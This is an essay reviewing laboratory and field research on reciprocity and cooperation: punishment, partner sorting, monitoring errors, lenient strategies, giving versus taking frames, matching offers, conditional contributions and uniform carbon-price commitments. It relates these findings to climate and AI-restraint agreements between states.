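In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied face-to-face talk combined with costly punishment among people who shared a common resource. Fehr and Gächter point out that these groups stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and that members could build reputations, so even selfish people had reasons to cooperate and punish.

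Expressions of disapproval can also serve as a mild punishment. Chaudhuri's (2010) literature survey, *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, lists them, along with advice, among the ways to sustain high contributions without fines. But according to the title of a later study, disapproval "does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment".

### Choosing partners

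Suppose eight people form two groups of four. Six of them match exactly what they last saw others give, and two always free-ride. If each group has one free rider, the matchers' contributions fall by a third every round. If both free riders are in the same group, the four matchers in the other group can go on giving 10 tokens each and earn 26 a round. The two matchers grouped with the free riders are worse off than they would be with only one, because their contributions fall by two thirds every round.

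When Kölle and colleagues sorted people in this way, those willing to return cooperation cooperated far more than the rest. Page, Putterman and Unel (2005) found that cooperators could also sort themselves into groups and sustain cooperation in them. Kamei and Putterman (2017) found that this worked less well when players knew less about how others had behaved.

Free riders would rather join the cooperators than each other, so the cooperators need a way to keep them out. In the token game, the three cooperators earn 24 each with or without the free rider, provided that each token given still returns 0.4 to every remaining member. A threat to exclude the free rider is more credible than a threat to stop giving, because stopping would reduce the cooperators' own earnings to 20 each.

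However, exclusion works only if the group can deny outsiders the benefits. An experimenter can withhold tokens from an expelled player, but a country expelled from a climate agreement still benefits from lower emissions. The members would have to withhold something else, such as trade.

### When the record is wrong

*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) tested what happens to punishment when people sometimes see the wrong contribution. At the University of New South Wales, 339 students played 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round they gave either all 20 of their tokens or none, and each token they gave paid 0.5 to every member. In about half the groups, the students knew that a contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing as "no contribution".

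| Punishment | Average contribution, accurate record | Earnings, accurate record | Average contribution, faulty record | Earnings, faulty record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Each token takes 3 | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Each token takes 6 | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With a faulty record, ordinary punishment more than doubled contributions but left people with 19.1 tokens a round, less than the 20 they would have earned if nobody had given or punished. They may also have earned less than the groups without punishment, but that difference is significant in a regression and not in a direct comparison of groups. With stronger punishment, people earned roughly as much as they did without punishment.

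When all three members contribute, there is a 27 percent chance that the record will wrongly show at least one of them as a free rider. Punished contributors were less likely to contribute in the next round. This effect was weaker, but still present, when their record had been wrong, perhaps because they could see why the others had punished them.

Such errors are especially damaging among people who match what they see. If one contribution in ten goes unrecorded, people who want to match the others exactly see, on average, only 90 percent of what the others gave. Their contributions then decay as if each of them wanted to give 10 percent less than the others. People who always give, or never give, don't react to the record, so they don't pass the error on.

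Errors that go in both directions also undermine matching. Two players who use tit-for-tat start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move. If one of them defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, the first then retaliates, and they continue taking turns until another error occurs. If each intended move has a probability e of turning into its opposite, and p is the probability that a player cooperates in one round, the probability in the next round is

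(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p).

Repeating this calculation moves the probability towards one half, and a smaller error rate only slows the decline. With an error rate of one in eight, cooperation falls from 87.5 percent in the first round to 55 percent in the eighth.

### Waiting for a second defection

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people cope with such errors. At Harvard, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round each time. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version. Players learned when their own move had gone wrong but could not tell whether a partner had defected on purpose. These are the results when the partner's benefit was 8:

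| Error rate | Kept cooperating after partner's first defection | Resumed cooperation after retaliating | Cooperated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

Fudenberg and colleagues call the first kind of behaviour leniency and the second forgiveness. They estimate that at the highest error rate, only 7 percent of players in this version used tit-for-tat, while 20 percent used tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. In the versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient. When the partner's benefit was only 3, always defecting was the most common strategy and earned the most. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to the entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's online record of replications.

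The payoffs make leniency more worthwhile when the benefit of cooperation is larger. Suppose the benefit is 8, and a partner defects for the first time. If it was a mistake and the partner plays tit-for-tat, retaliating starts a feud that loses the retaliator about 19 points over the expected remainder of the game, ignoring further errors. If the partner always defects, cooperating once more loses less than 2 points. Waiting for a second defection is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 9 percent chance that the first was a mistake. With a benefit of 3, a feud loses the retaliator little more than 2 points, and that chance has to be above 43 percent. People were also more lenient when the benefit was higher. Lenient strategies made up an estimated 18 percent of play when the benefit was 3 and at least 60 percent when it was higher.

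Leniency seems to have been mostly strategic. In a separate analysis, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand concluded that social preferences were not a key factor in who cooperated when cooperation was clearly in people's own interest.

But a partner who knows about the leniency can exploit it. Someone who defects every other round never defects twice in a row, so tit-for-two-tats never retaliates. With a benefit of 8 and no errors, the cheater averages 7 points a round and the lenient player 2, whereas both would get 6 from steady cooperation. Tit-for-two-tats was therefore not an equilibrium in any version of the experiment. Fudenberg and colleagues found no significant share of players who alternated this way, but their subjects changed partners after about eight rounds. A state that watches a rival for years, for example under an agreement to restrain AI, would have more time to learn how much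 the rival tolerates.

One way to deter this kind of cheating is to be lenient but unforgiving. A player can cooperate until two successive rounds have each included a defection by either side, then defect forever. With a benefit of 8 and an error rate of one in eight, both players doing this is an equilibrium. After a player cheats once, an accidental defection by either side in the next round would end cooperation permanently. But two honest players can lose cooperation too, because there is about a 5 percent chance that any two successive rounds will both contain an error.

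## Is it harder to reciprocate restraint than giving?

In the token game, players start with their own money and cooperate by giving some of it up. But many public goods, such as a fish stock or a stable climate, already exist, and people cooperate by not taking from them. Economists call the first situation provision and the second maintenance.

The token game has a maintenance version with exactly the same payoffs. The common project starts with 80 tokens, the four players start with none, and each may withdraw up to 20. If a player withdraws w tokens and the whole group withdraws W, that player earns

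w + 0.4 × (80 − W).

A player who leaves g tokens in the project has withdrawn 20 − g, and substituting 20 − g into the payoff formula gives the original formula. If three players withdraw nothing and the fourth withdraws 20, the fourth earns 44 and the others earn 24 each, just as when three players give everything and the fourth keeps everything.

Anyone who cares only about how much each player ends up with should therefore behave the same way in both games. If people behave differently, they may be reacting to the wording, which can describe the same choice as helping or harming others, or to who holds the tokens at the start.

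### The same game in different words

*Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (Andreoni, 1994) changed only the wording of its experiment. People often cooperate in public goods experiments, but they behave much more selfishly in experiments on shared resources or competing firms. Andreoni suspected this was partly because their choices help others in the first kind and harm them in the second.

Eighty economics students played in groups of five that changed every round. In each round, every student divided 60 tokens between a private account and a group account. Half read that each token in the group account would earn half a cent for every member. The other half read that each token in the private account would cost every other member half a cent. To keep the payoffs the same, the second half also received 120 cents automatically each round, the amount each member would earn from the other four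 if they put all their tokens in the group account.

| | Described as helping others | Described as harming others |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, round 1 | 47.5% | 27.8% |
| Average contribution, round 10 | 20.9% | 1.0% |
| Average contribution, all rounds | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Choices to contribute nothing, all rounds | 34.5% | 63.5% |

Andreoni concluded that the warm glow of doing good is stronger than the "cold prickle" of doing harm. When he asked the students afterwards which choices would earn them the most, all but one answered correctly. This makes confusion a less likely explanation, although they could have learned the answer during the ten rounds they had played.

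The effect depends on who is playing and on the payoffs. Park (2000), in *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle*, also found lower contributions under the negative description, mainly among people with an individualistic outlook. The description made little difference to people with a cooperative outlook. Isaksen, Brekke and Richter, in *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons*, confirmed Andreoni's result in a linear game but found no effect in a non-linear public goods game or a game about a shared resource. In those two games, as in the two-country example, a selfish player does best by contributing less when others contribute more, which works against any wish to reciprocate.

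Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, changed only the game's name in an experiment with 188 people in Zurich. People gave more in the repeated game when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game", but the name did not change the pattern of conditional cooperation in their contribution tables. A friendlier name may therefore raise contributions without making people more willing to reciprocate.

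### Starting with a full pool

Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, changed who held the tokens at the start. In their three main experiments, 704 Nottingham students faced either the provision game or the maintenance game. They first filled in a table of contributions or withdrawals (the strategy method). Their answers put them into these groups:

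| | Provision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 64% | 42% |
| Free riders | 17% | 28% |
| Others | 19% | 30% |

The students then played the game itself. In the first experiment, 288 of them played once. In the second, 256 played 27 rounds in groups that changed every round, and in the third, 160 played 27 rounds in fixed groups. They didn't know how many rounds there would be. A fourth experiment, with another 172 students in fixed groups, added punishment.

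| Average number of tokens in the project, out of 80 | Provision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| Reshuffled groups, first round | 29.5 | 22.7 |
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Fixed groups, first round | 41.3 | 27.7 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| Fixed groups with punishment, all rounds | 44.1 | 43.1 |

Students who started with a full pool took so much out that less remained than others had put into an empty pool. We might have expected maintenance to be easier, because people tend to leave things as they are. The difference nearly disappeared over time only in reshuffled groups, because cooperation there collapsed in both games.

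Staying with the same partners also helped less under maintenance. It raised the average pool from 8.2 to 16.9 tokens under provision, but only from 7.0 to 10.6 under maintenance, an increase that was not statistically significant. So maintenance may weaken strategic cooperation as well as the preference to reciprocate.

In the fixed groups without punishment, Gächter and colleagues found that students under maintenance responded less to others, both when others had cooperated more than they had and when others had cooperated less. The second result contradicts one possible explanation, that people under maintenance retaliate more when others take too much.

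To check that the result did not depend on how they had defined the types, Gächter and colleagues also had an algorithm group similar tables together. As in the original classification, conditional cooperators were rarer under maintenance. Students who matched others closely made up 39 percent under provision and 32 percent under maintenance. Weak conditional cooperators, who left or gave about 13 tokens when the others left or gave all 20, made up 20 percent under provision but only 7 percent under maintenance.

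With punishment, the two pools were almost the same size. For the same shortfall, students punished each other more under maintenance, and those they punished then increased their cooperation more. A group that needs harsher punishment to keep the same pool may still end up poorer, because each punishment point cost the punisher 1 unit of money and the recipient 3.

### Why might not taking count for less?

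Gächter and colleagues suggest that people see giving as more generous than not taking. Giving does something for the group, whereas not taking merely leaves things as they were. If restraint looks less generous, people will feel less need to return it.

Gächter, Kölle and Quercia tested this in *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods* (2022). They asked 185 students and 401 American online workers to rate the kindness of three group members on a scale from −100 to 100. People rated giving 10 or 20 tokens as kinder than leaving the same number in the pool, although for 20 tokens the difference among online workers was not quite significant. They also rated giving nothing as less kind than taking everything. Ratings therefore varied more with others' behavior when group members gave to the pool than when they took from it, which fits the stronger reciprocity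 in giving.

Most theories of social preferences can't explain this difference. If people only dislike unequal earnings, they should fill in the table the same way in both games, because the earnings are the same. Standard theories of reciprocity define kindness by its effect on payoffs, so they also predict no difference.

Another possibility is that the description of a game changes what people expect. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2006), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice*, argue that descriptions influence beliefs, which influence what people want to do. The contribution tables rule out the simplest version of this, because they specify what the others do. People might still feel guiltier about letting others down under provision if they think the others expect more of them. But when Gächter and colleagues asked roughly 750 people how guilty they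 would feel about free riding, they reported, if anything, more guilt under maintenance.

According to Gächter and colleagues, the theory that fits best is "revealed altruism", which James Cox and colleagues proposed in 2008. It assumes that a generous act provokes a stronger response when it changes the existing situation than when it preserves that situation. But it doesn't explain why people would see giving nothing as less kind than taking everything.

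It is also unclear why people punish more under maintenance, even though they consider taking everything less unkind than giving nothing. Gächter and colleagues suggest that harsher punishment makes up for weaker voluntary cooperation. That may be its effect, but it doesn't explain why a person would want to punish a less unkind act more severely.

### Is the difference just confusion?

People who misunderstand the token game can look like conditional cooperators, and they might misunderstand one version more often than the other. To check, Gächter and colleagues asked 696 new students eight questions about the game before the students filled in their tables, and paid them for correct answers. Four questions asked how to earn the most for oneself or for the group. Under provision, 37 percent of students got at least one of these four wrong, compared with 29 percent under maintenance. Thirteen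 percent under provision wrongly thought that a selfish person should give more when others give more, and 5 percent made the equivalent mistake under maintenance.

| | Conditional cooperators, provision | Conditional cooperators, maintenance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 51% | 34% | 17 points |
| Without those who made that specific mistake | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
| Without those who got any of the four questions wrong | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

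Confusion could therefore account for up to two fifths of the gap, but it does not appear to explain the rest. The comparison is imperfect, because removing more students from one game than from the other can leave groups that differ in other ways.

Gächter and colleagues report that Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017) reached a different conclusion when they compared the two games among 2,042 people representative of the Danish population. Once they allowed for misunderstanding, the difference in conditional cooperation was no longer statistically significant. Misunderstanding was more common in the Danish study, affecting 51 percent under provision and 41 percent under maintenance. The Danish participants also answered comprehension questions at the end, while the Nottingham students answered theirs first. Answering first may have helped the students understand the game or made them think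 more about money. Neither study shows how large the difference would be among people who fully understood the incentives.

### Do other experiments find the same?

Gächter and colleagues repeated their comparison with about 700 American online workers. Conditional cooperators were again more common under provision (80 percent) than under maintenance (67 percent), and both shares were higher than in Nottingham. When the workers then played a single round, they gave 52 percent of their tokens under provision and left 39 percent in the pool under maintenance.

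The types were also fairly stable. When 119 of the Nottingham students filled in the same kind of table four months later, 66 percent were the same type again under provision and 59 percent under maintenance. Chance alone would have produced 46 and 35 percent.

Gächter and colleagues cite ten earlier studies, of which four found more cooperation in giving games, one found more in taking games, and five found no significant difference. They argue that we should expect such mixed results from small samples. They simulated 1,000 experiments, each time randomly drawing 60 people's tables and expectations for each game. Cooperation was lower under maintenance in 70 percent of the simulations, and 11 percent lower in the median simulation.

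This explains how a real effect could produce conflicting studies, but it is not independent evidence for the effect, because the simulated players came from the same experiments. The 70 percent also includes simulations in which maintenance did only slightly worse, so an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference less than 70 percent of the time.

The earlier studies also differed in what they changed. Cartwright (2016), in *A comment on framing effects in linear public good games*, separates the choice between giving and taking from whether the instructions emphasise benefits or harm. A taking game can emphasise benefits by asking how many tokens to leave in the pool, or harm by asking how many to withdraw. Cartwright acknowledges in a supplement that classifying instructions this way requires judgement. By this standard, the Nottingham experiments changed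 both at once, because students either contributed to an empty pool or withdrew from a full one. They therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from who holds the tokens at the start and how much from the wording.

Two experiments separated some of these features. Cox (2015), in *Decomposing the effects of negative framing in linear public goods games*, found that people, especially men, cooperated less when deciding how much to take than when deciding how much to give. Presenting outcomes as losses instead of gains did not have this effect, so a general dislike of losses is unlikely to be the reason. But Cartwright and Ramalingam (2019), in *Framing effects in public good games*, varied giving and taking separately from benefits and harm, and found that neither changed the average group contribution. Taking did make individual choices more extreme, with more free riding but somewhat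 higher contributions from others.

The effect on total cooperation is thus less certain than the effect on conditional cooperation, which Gächter and colleagues found in three large samples. Many of the goals that people hope to achieve through reciprocity, including limiting climate change and perhaps restraint in AI development, require parties to refrain from taking. Gächter and colleagues therefore warn that conditional cooperation may be less powerful in such cases than experiments on giving suggest, and that punishment or other incentives may be needed more.

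### Are people more generous when they take?

Experiments with a simpler game seem to suggest the opposite. In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who has no say. In the taking game, the other person holds the money at first, and the dictator decides how much to take. Flage's *Taking games* (2024) combined 39 experiments and found that the other person ended up with 35.5 percent of the money when dictators took, but only 27.5 percent when they gave.

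This may depend on whose money it is. A dictator in the taking game takes money from a particular person, while the tokens in the maintenance game belong to the group. The difference Flage found was larger when participants had earned their money or when the recipient was a charity. The available options matter too. According to Gächter and colleagues, people give less in an ordinary dictator game when they can also take some of the other person's money.

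More importantly, the recipient does nothing before the dictator chooses, so the dictator has no restraint to reciprocate. People could be more generous to a passive stranger when taking than when giving, and still respond less to other people's restraint than to their giving. The Nottingham tables offer slight evidence of this. Gächter and colleagues' algorithm also found two groups of students who would contribute about 15 tokens or more even if the others contributed nothing. These groups made up 18 percent of students under maintenance and 9 percent under provision. Some of them may have misunderstood the game, since in the 2022 experiment the students who were neither free riders nor conditional cooperators made the most mistakes under maintenance.

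## Which conditional rules work when people play them?

If people reciprocate restraint less readily than giving, they may need a rule that makes cooperation profitable or builds in reciprocity. Experimenters have tested rules that let people pay part of each other's contributions, offer to contribute only if enough others do, or negotiate one contribution level for everyone. Most of these experiments asked people to give to a public good rather than refrain from taking from one, so the rules might work less well for restraint.

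### Paying part of a partner's contribution

Joel Guttman tested his idea of matching in the laboratory in 1986. In *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, combined contributions fell at first but later recovered. People contributed more when others did, which is the opposite of crowding out, and Guttman saw this as support for his theory. But conditional cooperators also give more when others do, even if nobody has offered to match contributions, so the pattern alone doesn't show why people responded as they did.

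Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004), in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment*, report that Andreoni and Varian's preplay contracts raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from one third to two thirds. In their own experiment, Bracht, Figuières and Ratto tried similar offers in a game where people choose how much to contribute.

Thirty people played in fixed pairs. In each round, both partners had 50 points to divide between a public good and a private account. Every point in the public good paid 1 point to each partner. A player who kept c points earned

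5c − c²/20

from the private account, so each extra point kept was worth less than the last. A selfish player gives 10 points whatever the partner does. The pair then gives 20 in total and each earns 140. They would do best by giving 20 each, which would earn them 145 each.

The pairs played 20 rounds without offers and then 20 with them. In the rounds with offers, each player first chose what share of the partner's contribution to pay. Both then chose their contributions, and the computer made the payments, so nobody could break an offer. An offer to pay half lowers the partner's price of contributing by as much as a promise to match one for one. In equilibrium, both partners offer half and give 20.

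As in the two-country example, even a one-sided offer benefits the player who makes it. If both players are selfish and one offers to pay 30 percent while the other offers nothing, the one who offers would earn about 144 and the other about 139.

Bracht and colleagues had another 54 people play 20 ordinary rounds followed by 20 rounds with a tax. The partner who gave less had to pay the other a fixed fraction of the difference between their contributions. The players could not choose the fraction or opt out.

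| Average total contribution of a pair | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 | Rounds 11–15 | Rounds 16–20 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before offers | 35.7 | 30.5 | 29.2 | 24.4 | 20 |
| With offers | 37.1 | 34.1 | 31.8 | 31.7 | 40 |
| Before the tax of 1/3 | 35.5 | 29.6 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 20 |
| With the tax of 1/3 | 38.4 | 30.9 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 30 |
| Before the tax of 9/19 | 36.5 | 28.0 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 20 |
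| With the tax of 9/19 | 52.2 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 39.0 | 38 |

When the offers began, contributions jumped from 24.4 to 37.1. Most of this jump may have been a restart effect, since the same pairs had started at 35.7 without offers. The offers mainly slowed the decline in contributions. By the last five rounds, pairs were giving 7.3 points more than they had at the same stage without offers (95 percent confidence interval 3.2 to 11.4). The difference in earlier rounds was not statistically significant.

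The pairs still fell well short of 40. This is more likely because the offers were harder to understand, as Bracht and colleagues observed, than because players lost few points by making mistakes. Players had to make two decisions, and to choose a good offer they had to work out how it would change what both of them gave. A player who gave 25 instead of 20 in equilibrium did lose only about 0.3 points out of 145, but losses were about as small under the higher tax, and there the pairs ended up close to the prediction.

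In the version of their paper published in 2008, Bracht and colleagues again conclude that both rules raise contributions, but the tax does so more predictably. States have no higher authority to impose such a tax, so they would have to rely on something more like the offers.

### Offers that wait for enough others

People can also make their contributions depend on how many others contribute. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) proposes such a rule, and *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) compares it with ordinary giving.

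The 195 subjects played in groups of five that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone had 10 points and could contribute all of them or none. Each contribution paid 6 points to every member. In some groups, people decided whether to contribute. In others, they stated how many of the other four had to contribute before they would, or refused to contribute whatever the others did. A computer then found the largest set of contributors that satisfied everyone's conditions and collected their points.

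| Conditions the five players state | Number who contribute | Each contributor earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five refuse | 0 | – | 10 |
| Three require two others, two refuse | 3 | 18 | 28 |
| Four require three others, one refuses | 4 | 24 | 34 |
| All five require the other four | 5 | 30 | – |
| Four require the other four, one refuses | 0 | – | 10 |

In the ordinary game, a player who free-rides while the other four contribute earns 34 instead of 30. If the other four have each committed to contribute only if everyone does, free-riding leaves everybody with 10, so even a selfish player prefers to contribute.

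The rule has many other Nash equilibria, including one where three people contribute and two refuse. But either of those two could safely offer to contribute if the other four do, because nothing changes unless both make the offer. If both do, all five contribute and everyone earns 30. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if people avoid offers that could leave them worse off, and otherwise move towards higher payoffs, only efficient outcomes will last, which in this game means four or five contributors. An outcome with four can last because the free rider would lose by joining, and the others would lose by holding out for a fifth.

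Reischmann tested the rule in two settings. In one, everyone benefited from the public good and knew that the others did too. In the other, each person had a 20 percent chance of not benefiting at all, and players did not know who else benefited. These are the contribution rates in the last ten rounds, leaving out the people who did not benefit:

| | Ordinary giving | Conditional offers |
|---|---|---|
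| Everyone benefits | 60% | 93% |
| Some may not benefit | 53% | 81% |

When everyone benefited, contribution rates were similar at first under ordinary giving and conditional offers. They then fell under ordinary giving and rose under conditional offers. In the last four rounds, every group with conditional offers had at least four contributors.

When some people might not benefit, contributions under conditional offers dropped sharply at the end. Some players tried to free-ride on a group whose offers depended on one another, and everyone's contributions collapsed. This dependence makes free riding unprofitable, but it also means one or two people can bring down the whole arrangement, by mistake or on purpose.

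The groups largely reached the predicted outcomes, but not in the way the theory assumes. In each setting, more than 90 percent of offers were at least as good for the player as repeating their previous offer would have been, given what the others had just done. But only 41 percent of offers when everyone benefited, and 53 percent when some might not, also met the theory's standard of safety. Players could see everyone's past conditions, which may have helped them find an arrangement that worked.

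Conditional offers raised contributions somewhat more than offers to pay part of a partner's contribution, when we measure how far contributions rose from the selfish prediction towards the best total. In the last ten rounds, offers to pay raised this share from 34 to 59 percent, a gain of 25 points. Conditional offers brought gains of 33 and 28 points. Final contribution rates show a much larger advantage for conditional offers, but Reischmann's groups also gave more without any special rule. Cooperation was also far more valuable in Reischmann's game, where it could triple everyone's earnings, than in the game with offers to pay, where it could add less than 4 percent.

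### One commitment for everyone

With a common commitment, people negotiate a single level or rule that binds all who accept it. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2014 that governments should negotiate one carbon price, meaning a charge on each tonne of carbon emissions, instead of separate national targets. In the two-country example, a country choosing only for itself contributes 4 but would propose 6 if its proposal applied to both.

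*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tested the idea with groups of four people who stood to gain different amounts from cooperating. Participants negotiated anonymously by computer, and the instructions never mentioned climate change. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, as governments did in Paris. Others negotiated a complex common commitment tailored to each member, as in Kyoto, or a uniform minimum contribution.

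The uniform minimum led to the most cooperation. Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, report that those who took part contributed almost the efficient amount. Somewhat fewer people took part than with individual commitments, but free riding by the rest had only a small effect.

Schmidt and Ockenfels also tested all three kinds of commitment without enforcement. The uniform commitment again worked best, but it was also the one that enforcement helped most. One reason may be that ambitious promises are more tempting to break. In the two-country example, a country gains by breaking a mutual promise of 6, but not one of 4.

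### Students negotiating as governments

Hofmann and colleagues tried the same comparison in a setting closer to real diplomacy. They worked with Model United Nations associations, whose members simulate UN conferences, at six universities in Germany and Switzerland. At each university, 20 students represented ten countries in two committees, which negotiated for a day.

One committee set a non-binding goal for world emissions, and each country that supported the resolution then chose its own binding cut. The other committee negotiated a carbon price that bound every supporting country. To make the results comparable, Hofmann and colleagues told the delegates to assume that a price of 60 dollars would keep emissions at their 2010 level and a price of 120 dollars would cut them by 40 percent. A resolution needed five votes, and any country that did not support it would increase its emissions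 by 40 percent.

The committees with individual commitments set goals about as ambitious as those of the carbon-price committees, but the countries' own commitments, though binding, fell short of these goals. The carbon-price committees agreed on substantially larger cuts for 2050 and spread the burden more evenly.

More countries also joined when the committee negotiated a single price, which surprised Hofmann and colleagues. Part of the reason was that delegates for oil and gas exporters such as Russia and Saudi Arabia offered to take part if the others kept the price low. These countries lose more from other countries' carbon prices than from their own. A common commitment can therefore draw in a reluctant party by giving it influence over everyone else, though the others may have to accept a weaker agreement.

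The experiment made a common price easier to reach than it would be for governments. Delegates in the carbon-price committees learned at the start that countries had already agreed to have a uniform price and that a border tax would accompany it, which may have made staying out less attractive. The delegates were also students who bore none of the costs they agreed to. Their material reward for representing a country faithfully was a chance to win a cinema voucher worth about 10 euros, although they may have cared about playing their part well.

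### Who may stay out?

A common commitment can fail because people stay out, but requiring everyone to join can also weaken it. Hofmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Dannenberg and others (2014) in which a minimum contribution bound every member of a group. The minimum rose over time towards the best level in about 60 percent of groups and stayed low throughout in the other 40 percent. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that one unwilling member could hold down everyone's contribution, whereas under a voluntary rule the others could have gone ahead without that person.

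Kosfeld and others tested a voluntary arrangement in 2009 in which members had to contribute everything they had, while non-members could give what they liked. Groups set it up in about half of all cases, and most of those arrangements included everyone in the group.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, studied a rule under which members contribute to a public good and impose tariffs on anyone who does not join. If outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs, a country benefits from joining only once enough others have joined, and may not benefit even then. A country that joins too early faces tariffs from most of its trading partners and must also contribute to the public good.

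Barrett and Dannenberg compared two ways of starting such an agreement. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote linked trade to the public good for the whole group. Under the multilateral rule, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it that joining became worthwhile for everyone else. Groups attempted the link less often under the multilateral rule, but their attempts were more likely to succeed, and they did better overall.

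A threshold of this kind avoids the weakness of a treaty that requires every country to sign, which is that the others must threaten to abandon the agreement if one country stays out. The tariffs give the last country a reason to join even if the others go ahead without it.

### Pledges and leaders

Under the Paris Agreement, governments announce what they intend to do and later review each other's progress. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a version of this "pledge and review" process in 2016. According to Hofmann and colleagues, the pledges did not increase contributions over time.

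A party's pledge may have more influence if it specifies what that party will add in return for what the others do. Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate leadership by conditional commitments*, tested such promises in groups with one leader and three followers. They varied how credible the promise was and how much the followers would gain if the leader carried it out.

Helland and colleagues found that promises that were credible or mattered a great deal to followers had a significant positive effect on both the followers' contributions and the total, but only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts. Purely selfish followers would not care how much the leader stood to gain, so concern about fairness probably influenced the response. That concern could be a problem for small offers to match, which mainly benefit the country that makes them.

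### Is it the condition or the binding?

| Rule and group size | Could people break their commitments? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to pay part of a partner's contribution (2) | No | Pairs gave 31.7 with offers and 24.4 without, in the last five rounds |
| Tax of 9/19 on giving less than a partner (2) | No | Pairs gave 39.0 with the tax and 23.0 without, in the last five rounds |
| Offers to contribute if enough others do (5) | No | 93% contributed with offers and 60% without when everyone benefited; 81% and 53% when some might not |
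| Uniform minimum contribution (4) | Only in the version without enforcement | More cooperation than with individual or complex commitments, in both versions |
| Uniform carbon price in simulated negotiations (10) | No | Larger cuts and more participants than with binding individual commitments |
| Tariffs on outsiders, if enough players vote for them | No | Fewer attempts but more success than when one vote was enough |
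| Pledge and review | Yes | Pledges did not raise contributions over time |
| A leader's conditional promise (4) | Credibility varied | Credibility helped only when the leader did not gain disproportionately |

The experiments with offers to pay and offers to contribute can't separate the effect of making an offer conditional from the effect of making it binding. Unlike in ordinary giving, players could make their contributions or payments depend on what others did, and the computer made them keep their word. Without that enforcement, a player could have persuaded the others to contribute and then kept his or her own points.

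The simulated climate negotiations come closer to isolating the effect of the condition, because commitments were binding in both committees. Countries still promised too little when each chose its own cut, so enforcement cannot explain the larger cuts under a common price. Most likely, countries agreed to larger cuts because each knew that a higher price would also bind the others. The border tax makes this conclusion less certain for participation than for the level of the price.

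Schmidt and Ockenfels varied both the kind of commitment and whether it was enforceable. A uniform commitment, like Casari and Cason's bonus offers, increased cooperation even when people could break it, so some of its advantage does not depend on enforcement. This may be because, with a single number, conditional cooperators know what to expect from each other and can easily see who has fallen short. Enforcement adds to this effect by removing the temptation to give less than agreed.

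## Do states reciprocate as laboratory subjects do?

Unlike the students who negotiated as governments in the Model United Nations experiment, real governments answer to voters, companies and armed forces. Real governments also decide through ministries and parliaments, the stakes are far higher than 20 tokens, and the industries that would pay for a contribution lobby against it. These differences could weaken reciprocity, since a minister may not feel free to spend public money to satisfy a personal sense of fairness. But reciprocity could also be stronger between states, since they can't avoid each other and expect to interact for decades.

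We therefore can't use the share of conditional cooperators among students to predict how many states would match one another. Better evidence comes from what governments have done, what their citizens want, and how groups and experienced negotiators play similar games.

### Forty years of great-power relations

Political scientists have looked for reciprocity between states in event data, which list one state's reported actions towards another and score each by how friendly or hostile it was. Edward Azar compiled one such dataset, the Conflict and Peace Data Bank, from the *New York Times* and regional newspapers. It covers 1948 to 1978, with positive scores for cooperation and negative scores for conflict.

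In 1990, Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street*, examined four decades of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Studies of this kind estimate how each state's behaviour depends on what all of them did shortly before. A simplified equation for American behaviour towards the Soviet Union would be:

American action this month = a × American action last month + b × Soviet action last month + c × Chinese action last month.

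If a is large, the United States mostly keeps doing what it did before, perhaps out of bureaucratic routine. If b is positive, it responds in kind to Soviet cooperation and hostility. With a b of 0.3, for example, a Soviet concession that scores 10 would raise the American score by 3 the following month. With similar equations for the other two states, researchers can trace how an initiative by one state affects all three.

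Goldstein and Freeman were answering critics who doubted that countries behave as theories of reciprocity assume. They found evidence that the three powers did respond to each other. A later analysis from 1991, meant to correct measurement and specification errors in earlier work, described all three as behaving with a fairly stable mix of routine and reciprocity. The links between them were complex and uneven, so one state could respond to another more strongly than the other did in return.

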